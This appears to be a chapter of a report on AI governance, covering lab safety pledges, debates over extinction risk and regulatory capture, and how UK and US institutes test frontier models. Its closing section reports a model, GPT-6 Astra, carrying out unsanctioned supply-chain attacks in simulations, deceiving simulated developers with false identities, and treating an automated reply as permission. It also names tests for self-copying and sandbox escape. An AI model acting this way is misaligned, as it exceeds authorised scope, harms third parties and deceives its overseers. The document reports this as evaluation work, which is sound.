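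These grades record experts' opinions of what companies should do, and the institute that commissions them has campaigned for years for more caution. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model performs. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Google and the other three companies had all signed at Seoul. Outsiders can check whether a published pledge has changed by comparing two documents, so this finding is better evidence than most of the grades.

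By March 2026, twelve companies, including Anthropic, had adopted the kind of framework promised in Seoul, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. If that count is complete, at least four of the sixteen original signatories had no such framework a year after the deadline.

### Google and the missing model card

Google had scored well on public reporting in the study of the White House commitments, including the point for publishing safety evaluations. Less than three months after the study's cut-off date, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most capable model, without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and limits. Fortune (2025) reported the omission on 9 April, about two weeks after the launch, and critics said Google had broken the promises it made to the White House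 and in Seoul.

According to *Open Letter Background Information*, a chronology by the activist group PauseAI, Google published its first safety report on a model almost a month after the model became available, and the report did not mention outside testing. On 28 April the company added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. Further technical reports up to June also did not name them or state whether any government had taken part.

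In August, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 UK lawmakers had signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. One of them, Des Browne, warned of "a dangerous race" if leading companies treated such commitments as optional. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the outside testers AISI, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It acknowledged that AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's release.

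So AISI did test Gemini 2.5 Pro, as Google said, but its results could not have influenced the decision to release the model. Whether this broke the Seoul promise depends on the clause. PauseAI claimed only that Google had violated the "spirit" of the first commitment, on assessing risks. It called the breach of the eighth, on explaining how outsiders take part, explicit, because Google had not answered even when reporters asked about government involvement. The second charge is much stronger. None of this shows that the model was dangerous. The letter asked Google to set a timetable for future safety reports, which is sensible because it is hard to call a report late without a due date.

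### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

The Gemini dispute was about paperwork, but in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central promise of its own framework when it released version 3.0 of the RSP. Earlier versions had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks at acceptable levels, and to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

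Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises unconditionally to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons. For AI that could double the pace of AI progress, the policy recommends that the industry defend model weights against very capable attackers, including states, and make a strong argument that models will not cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic's own plan for such AI is less definite. The company will pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, and publish its findings, but it does not guarantee that the result will be safe enough.

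Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then wait until it can make one too. Anthropic promises no delay in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is when competition is most likely to discourage caution.

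In place of the pledge, the company promises more information. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and the riskier models it uses only internally, and explaining why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It will also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one goal, an automated system for finding ways around its weapons filters, about three months early. An outside expert must review a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk.

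Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: its thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet the highest standards alone. It cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Its main argument, though, was that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

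Suppose Northgate's work carries a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and Calder's carries an independent 3 per cent chance, making the total just under 4 per cent. If Northgate pauses and Calder carries on as before, the total falls to 3 per cent. A pause by Northgate therefore makes the world less safe only if it raises Calder's risk by about a third or more, perhaps because Calder hires Northgate's researchers or no longer has a careful rival to imitate. Anthropic gave up a definite restraint because of a forecast of this kind. The forecast is plausible, but the RSP contains no estimate of the effect, and Anthropic acknowledged in it that the situation "has not yet arisen".

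The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still took the pledge as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

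Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to accept it. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own pledges without publishing more in return. They noted that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, unlike a report. They also thought that if regulation was the only solution to the collective problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for it. But they had never thought the company was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. The old rules had also given Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a halt.

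That defence is fair to Anthropic, but accepting it means accepting most of the case against voluntary pledges. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. The Seoul promise, in Freshfields' summary, had no exception for what competitors did. It is hard to see how a company can keep that promise while reserving the right to proceed when it considers the industry's total risk high and its own contribution small.

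Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. At the end of November it did so, pausing the general release of new advanced models and delaying the early training of its next one by six weeks, until January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research its successors. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares, listed less than two weeks earlier, rose on the news. Restraint is evidently still possible without a binding pledge, though Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the delays as costly. But a six-week delay that the company calls proactive is a much easier test than an indefinite halt while rivals overtake it.

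### What voluntary promises are good for

Speed is the best argument for voluntary promises. The White House secured its first commitments about nine weeks after the May 2023 Senate hearing, whereas California's duties for frontier developers took effect two and a half years later. Companies in several countries can also make the same promise at once without a treaty, as they did at Seoul.

Companies also had expertise that legislators lacked. In 2023 nobody knew how to write a good threshold for biological risk, and Anthropic learned by trying that its first attempts were ambiguous. It could correct a bad testing schedule by amending a document, while a legislature might have needed years. The companies' promises then served as a draft for law in California, New York and the European Union, which have all begun to require the kind of framework that companies first wrote for themselves. California,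 however, mainly adopted the duty to assess risks and publish a framework, not the promise to stop.

Amodei also argues that competition can improve safety. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. The blogger thezvi accepts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this can work, but objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead by example, which encourages others to race as well. Copying the best company's practices does not make up for the extra speed if even those practices fall well short of what safety requires.

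Concerns about recruitment and reputation work best at getting companies to adopt practices that require little sacrifice. A company can add a filter, publish a model card or pay for outside tests and still compete, and on the whole the leading companies have done such things, if sometimes late. These concerns are less effective at getting a company to stop development, because it would bear the losses while everyone else shared the benefit. No published case shows a company permanently abandoning a frontier model because the model had passed the company's own threshold, and the 2026 index found that four leading companies had already weakened their promises to pause. The objection that voluntary promises fail under competition is therefore strongest for promises to pause, on which protection from extinction would most depend.

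Anthropic's own policy states that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. The White House accord of September 2026 adds auditors but remains voluntary, so a signatory that finds the terms too burdensome can still rewrite its promise, as Anthropic did in February.

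## 2023 to 2025: the objection that extinction talk distracts from present harms and favours large companies

Two objections to the extinction argument concern its effects and the motives behind it more than its truth. Some academics said talk of extinction drew attention and money away from people AI was already harming. Investors and several prominent AI researchers said it helped large companies obtain rules that would burden their rivals.

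### The charge of distraction

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell answered the pause letter on 31 March 2023, days after it appeared. In a statement published by the DAIR Institute (2023), they said the letter had failed to address three harms: companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale to make products that enriched a few firms, synthetic media was spreading prejudice and polluting the supply of information, and power was becoming concentrated in very few hands. This criticism was a little unfair, since the letter did warn about propaganda and lost jobs, and it called for watermarks on synthetic media, which the four supported.

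They also argued that the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the systems can do and shifts responsibility from companies to machines. If a program wrongly cuts off someone's welfare payments, the people to question are those who built it and those who chose to use it. The four wanted laws that would make developers disclose their training data and model designs and answer for their products' output. They wanted gig workers, artists and migrants to have a say in those laws, not only executives and academics.

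Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, likewise urged people to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science". After the one-sentence statement on extinction that May, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that a global priority should be pressing as well as important, and that if the signatories really thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres at once. This criticism applies to executives who signed and carried on as before, but a distant danger can still be urgent if the defences take many years to build.

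An editorial in *Nature* that June sided with the critics. According to *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), it called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He argued that dismissing a real extinction risk would do far more harm than taking a false one seriously, so those who want to set the subject aside carry the heavier burden of proof. He doubted that *Nature*'s editors had anything like the expertise to meet that burden.

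That is a good answer to those who dismiss extinction risk, but a weaker one to the complaint about priorities. Price acknowledges that time and money are finite and recommends work that addresses both near and distant risks. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) also wanted people to discuss both. But a government with limited money still has to choose how to divide it, and Price's principle requires taking extinction seriously without setting how much to spend on it.

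*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that people in rich countries can end up "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", and points to misinformation in Kenya that predates large language models. It also reports that the UK House of Lords considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, although the House accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

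### What happens when people read about extinction

The claim that extinction talk makes people care less about present harms can be tested, unlike the moral claim that those harms deserve priority. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the items from real ones in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms and benefits, how likely each was within ten years and how large its impact would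 be.

As expected, the headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The distraction objection depends on whether the headlines also changed how people rated immediate harms.

| Study | Participants | Change in ratings of immediate harms after existential headlines |
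|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability up 0.18 (five-point scale) |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | Impact down 0.42, likelihood up 0.36 (ten-point scales) |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability up 0.12 (five-point scale), impact up 0.11 and likelihood up 0.07 (ten-point scales) |

The fall of 0.42 in May is the only sign of distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and because that many tests will produce some striking results by chance, they corrected for the number. After the correction, the fall just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger study in June did not reproduce it, and none of the June changes in the table was significant after correction. However, the June study had no British participants, and each person rated every statement, whereas participants in May rated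 only one of each kind. Someone who sees bias and extinction side by side may rate them differently from someone who sees one alone.

In June people also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whatever they had read. Advocates have noticed this too. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when a campaign talks about jobs, relationships and mental health. They write that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation. If so, campaigners who want public support for regulation have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

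These experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction objection, in which fear of one risk pushes out fear of another. In comments published by the University of Zurich, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. But the critics were worried mainly about lawmakers, journalists and funders, who must divide limited time and money, whereas a survey participant can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten. A parliamentary committee that spends four of its ten hearing days on runaway AI has six left for everything else, even if its members worry about discrimination as much as before. Alarm about extinction might, however, persuade the committee to hold fifteen days of hearings. A proper test would compare hearings, budgets and grants with what they would have been without the alarm, which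 is much harder than measuring how people respond to headlines.

The events of 2023 give this objection mixed support. Present harms took up most of the Senate hearing in May, but the Bletchley summit in November concentrated on frontier models. The wording of some laws supports the critics more strongly. A hiring program that rejected 100,000 qualified applicants because of their race would not count as a catastrophic risk under California's SB 53, which requires deaths, serious injuries or property damage. Unless other laws deal with hiring, this gap does a good deal of harm if legislators think they have now dealt with AI. The European definition of systemic risk partly avoids the problem by including damage to fundamental rights.

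### Many small harms and one collapse

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh tried to reconcile the two camps by questioning the division between them. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the usual picture "decisive": a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people) abruptly kills everyone or ends humanity's prospects. Under her "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact, gradually weakening society's ability to absorb shocks, until one more event, which need not be very large, causes a collapse from which society cannot recover.

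She illustrates this with an imaginary world in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens, who censor themselves. Automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A coordinated AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents then leaves billions of people without electricity. A society with sound institutions might have survived the blackout, but in this world financial markets that AI had destabilised crash, people who no longer believe any official source riot, and governments dealing with crises at home cannot coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

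Kasirzadeh recognises that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, but replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects. The pandemic shows that a crisis can reach everywhere, but an existential catastrophe must also be permanent, and most economies recovered. The hypothesis therefore still needs an account of why survivors could not rebuild. Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She answers that regulators should monitor them for early warnings, and proposes computer simulations to refine the idea. But a regulator would not know when to act until someone identifies a measurable threshold.

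Kasirzadeh wants central control of advanced AI development to address the decisive route, with international monitoring like that for nuclear weapons. For the accumulative route, she wants separate bodies to watch finance, elections, infrastructure and other sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks that spread between banks. SB 53 would suit this second task badly because it defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident.

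Kasirzadeh's account gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about surveillance and disinformation. It offers less to Gebru and her co-authors, who consider exploitation wrong whether or not civilisation later collapses. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social harm has existential implications, so a legislature that protected people only from harms that could contribute to collapse would leave out many victims. Discrimination law is justified without an argument about extinction, and legislatures should not wait for one before passing it.

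### Who gains from a rule

*Nature*'s editorial also claimed that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Other critics believed instead that companies promoted fear because they wanted regulation. They called this regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its own interests.

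Capture can begin with costs that are the same for companies of every size. If lawyers, audits and reports cost every AI developer $5 million a year, Northgate, the imaginary developer with revenue of $2 billion, would spend 0.25 per cent of its revenue on them, and a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend 25 per cent. A licence also adds delay. If approval takes nine months and the start-up has enough cash for six, it closes before it is approved, while Northgate can keep operating on revenue from its existing products.

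Developers who publish their model weights cannot recall copies or supervise the strangers who use them. A rule requiring them to do so would amount to a ban on publication and would help companies that sell access to models on their own servers. Capture also occurs because lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the companies they intend to regulate, as the R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues. This happened to some extent in 2023, when Altman advised senators on which thresholds a licensing agency should use, and again when legislatures adopted the safety frameworks that companies had invented.

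Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*, reported that the venture capitalist compared the politics of AI regulation to Prohibition. The ban on alcohol was supported both by "Baptists", who sincerely thought drinking immoral, and by "bootleggers", who expected to grow rich by selling alcohol illegally. Andreessen said that people sincerely worried about AI likewise give cover to big companies that want "a government-protected cartel" against start-ups and open-source developers. His firm declined to say which companies he meant.

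Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain who had taught Altman at Stanford, said that large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open source, according to Business Insider. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture through "massive corporate lobbying", in an October 2023 post reproduced by DailyAI. Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat, Business Insider reported. Hinton's reply shows that the fear was not only a corporate invention, but it does not refute Andreessen's theory, which requires some sincere believers. LeCun himself said that Hinton was helping the companies "inadvertently".

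The people making this accusation also had commercial interests. Andreessen sat on Meta's board and his firm invests in start-ups, while LeCun worked for Meta, which published its model weights. Not all large companies warned of extinction, either. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told WIRED in 2023 that he was not at all worried about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has consistently dismissed such fears. Commercial interests are a reason to discount testimony from companies and investors alike, but they don't affect whether a model can help someone make a virus.

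### What the companies did

Large developers mostly did not support the bills that offered heavy rules, although one would expect them to if they wanted such rules to keep out competitors. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm, even though Altman had asked the US Senate to require licences a year before. OpenAI wrote to the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, that the subject belonged to the federal government. Anthropic first asked for amendments, including the removal of the state's power to penalise unsafe practices before any harm had occurred. Its requests influenced the text, making the duties lighter for all developers, including Anthropic. After the legislature changed the bill, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it.

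Anthropic is still the best case for the theory because, according to KQED, a year later it became the first large AI company to back Wiener's second bill, SB 53. On 14 October 2025, after the bill had become law, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

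A week later, Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had itself proposed an early version of that exemption. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, fourteen times the revenue threshold. Amodei slightly overstated the exemption, because a smaller company that trains a model above the law's compute threshold must still report critical safety incidents. But few start-ups can afford to train on that scale, and those that cannot owe nothing under the Act, so the extra cost for the start-up in the example above falls from 25 per cent of revenue to zero.

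Amodei also disputed Sacks's premise that Anthropic preferred state laws. He wrote that Anthropic wanted a single federal standard and had opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws because it offered no federal rule in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The threshold addresses Sacks's complaint about start-ups, but a subtler form of capture could still favour some large companies over others. Anthropic had published a safety framework in 2023, so a law requiring one meant little new work for it, while a large rival without one had to start from scratch. This may have given Anthropic an advantage, though probably a small one, since a company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford to write a framework and the fines are low. Anthropic's endorsement of the law may have been both sincere and useful to the company.

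Election spending suggests that the AI industry is not united behind strict rules. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, began in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers included Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. These were initial sums, not totals for the 2026 elections, but far more of the money supported light regulation than strict regulation. Industry influence is a real problem, but this evidence suggests it is more likely to produce weak rules than a cartel. A federal law that overrode state laws could also benefit large companies if it demanded little of them.

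### When a rule helps a company and is still right

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. The investor Gavin Baker had criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Amodei wrote in reply that his company tried to propose rules that slowed frontier developers and favoured smaller ones, and that everything depended on what a regulation contained. Sacks then warned that a regulator would become "a DMV for AI" (DMVs license American drivers), with long queues of models awaiting approval. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, compared AI companies with restaurants. Food-safety rules probably close a few restaurants and burden big chains less, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules.

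Sacks and Andreessen tend to run together the claim that a rule benefits large companies and the claim that it is unjustified. A restaurant chain may benefit from hygiene inspections that also prevent food poisoning. To show that a rule is unjustified, a critic has to argue that the harm is too small or unlikely, that the rule doesn't reduce it, or that a rule less damaging to competition would work as well. Evidence of who lobbied for the rule is a good reason to check these points carefully, but it doesn't establish any of them.

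By that standard, the capture objection is weak against SB 53, whose framework duties don't apply to small companies. It is much stronger against a general licence like the one Altman proposed, which would let an agency decide who may compete. A revenue threshold would weaken the objection to a licence too, but it could also exempt a small company with a very dangerous model. The comparison with restaurants is imperfect here, because a bad kitchen poisons its own customers and an inspector can close it the next day.

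Open models are the hardest case, because a revenue threshold does not help a large company that publishes its weights. Amodei said in 2026 that he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. If a model could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, and nobody could remove this ability before publication, a ban on publishing its weights would be right even though it would bring business to Anthropic and OpenAI. If the model offered no more help than a good textbook, the same ban would protect those companies' profits without saving any lives.

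## 2023 to 2026: how government institutes test frontier models

Since 2023, a British and an American government institute have run experiments to find out whether frontier models could guide an amateur through making a virus or could break into a company's network. They often test models before release, and mostly with the developer's consent.

### From safety to security

The British institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team that ministers set up in 2023 and turned into the AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit that November. It is now called the AI Security Institute and, according to its website, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *Updates on AISI's work*, a dated list of its publications, records that by February 2024 it had begun testing models before their release. That April it agreed to test models jointly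 with the new US AI Safety Institute, and by the end of the year the two had tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

The US institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. It reached its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The Trump administration converted it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI then renegotiated both agreements to reflect the administration's priorities. CAISI signed the new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By October, AISI was referring to a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", apparently a new name for CAISI.

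In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Critics who feared that attention to extreme risks would displace work on present harms could fairly cite this as an example, although the institute had never enforced discrimination law.

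AISI continued to work on loss of control after it was renamed. A month after the change, it set out its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control, and that spring it released RepliBench, a set of tests for whether an AI system could copy itself. In February 2026 the Alignment Project, a funding coalition that includes AISI, announced grants to 60 projects on making AI systems do what people intend, and its total funding reached £27 million. In April AISI reported on whether models would sabotage AI safety research. It also published more about fraud, child abuse material and other crime than it had before the renaming. Its publications do not show how it divided its budget.

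The effect in the United States is harder to judge. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, described its purpose as understanding frontier AI "and its national security implications". National security overlaps with loss of control, because a model that exceeds its instructions while hacking is a security problem. But an office concerned mainly with foreign adversaries has less reason to study a model that misleads its own developer.

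### A test from start to finish

Neither institute has a general legal right to a company's unreleased model, so a test begins with an agreement on what the testers will receive and when. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, CAISI's May 2026 agreements cover evaluation before and after release, and developers may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed.

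The developer then supplies a version of the model, often a checkpoint, which is a copy saved during development. Later checkpoints can be considerably stronger, so the testers may be examining a weaker version than customers eventually get.

Testers next decide whether to leave the safeguards on. They turn the filters off to learn what the model can do, or would try to do, if a thief stole its weights or a user got past the filters. Leaving the filters on lets them measure how much protection the filters give. A developer needs both results because a dangerous model behind a strong filter calls for different precautions from a harmless model behind a weak one.

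The testers then give the model tasks. AISI has 95 short cyberattack tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In a typical task, the model must find a weakness in a small, self-contained system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The testers run each task several times because a model may succeed once and fail the next time. They also cap the number of tokens (fragments of text) the model can read and write, which in effect limits how long it can work. To compare models over time, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, although it knows recent models do better with more.

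A test score means little without a human baseline, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) timed experts on over a third of its short tasks and asked experts to estimate times for the rest. It uses these times to work out a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in expert time, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that time horizons had doubled about every 4.7 months since late 2024 and that the two newest models were well above that trend. The exact rate is uncertain, partly because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI had few human timings for them.

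Finally, the testers report their findings to the developer, who decides what to do about them. The testers also publish some of the findings, though publication can come late. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, but its post about the test appeared on 28 September 2026, 25 days after OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Outsiders judging the release at the time therefore had only OpenAI's account.

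### What the institutes measure

AISI has tested models in four main areas since at least May 2024.

| Area | What testers want to know | Example of AISI's work |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Whether a model gives useful help with dangerous laboratory work | Testing whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information |
| Cyber | Whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses, including over many steps | Short tasks and simulated company networks |
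| Autonomy | Whether a model could copy itself, escape from a sealed environment or sabotage work | RepliBench, and a test of escapes from "sandboxes" |
| Safeguards | Whether filters and monitors withstand a determined attacker | An automated technique that got past the best-defended systems |

Biology is the hardest of these to test realistically, because testers cannot let a volunteer make a real pathogen to see whether the model helped. Instead, they may ask the model hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically, or set it longer scientific problems. A model that answers well may still be of little use to someone with little practical skill and no laboratory. Cyber tests, by contrast, can simulate nearly the whole attack.

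Some of the biological work concerns open models, which a filter on the developer's servers can't protect. In October 2026 AISI reported on protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The removal worked and left other abilities largely intact, but further training of the published model might undo it, so this method may delay misuse of an open model without permanently preventing it.

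The autonomy tests bear most directly on existential risk. If a model cannot copy itself to other computers or get out of its test environment, people can switch it off after a mistake. A model that can do either of these things has an ability it would need to resist correction, though it may never use that ability.

### The simulated networks

AISI first tested models with short hacking puzzles. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these were limited in complexity and poorly represented the monitoring that defenders do. AISI therefore began building "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long series of actions to reach its goal.

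One range, called The Last Ones, imitates an attack on a small company's network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

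In May AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to establish that the newer checkpoint was better at this range. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. Better evidence of improvement comes from a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The earlier checkpoint could not complete it, and the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

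Both ranges were easy targets in important respects. AISI gave the models network access at the start, nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had been given access, but AISI could not say how the model would do against good defences.

The AI Security Institute then built a harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company with sensitive research and has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed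 run (12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The newer model took about 15 hours in a median run and cost $168.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether they could have broken in from outside. It is still strong evidence of progress, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed and both newer models succeeded every time. AISI plans to test one starting point outside the network and one inside it next time.

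### What GPT-6 Astra did without permission

A model's willingness to do harm can matter as much as its ability. AISI's September report on GPT-6 Astra dealt mainly with willingness, testing whether the model would attack targets that nobody had told it to attack during a hacking exercise. For safety, AISI used other language models to simulate the whole exercise, including the internet. It also switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

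The report focused on supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that many people use. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, though AISI gave GPT-5.5 a smaller set of tests. Astra also used false identities to deceive the software's simulated developers.

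One explanation is that the instructions were unclear and Astra mistook a gap in the rules for permission. AISI tested this by rewriting the instructions to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated the reply as approval, even after noting in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its limits but went ahead because it considered the action harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

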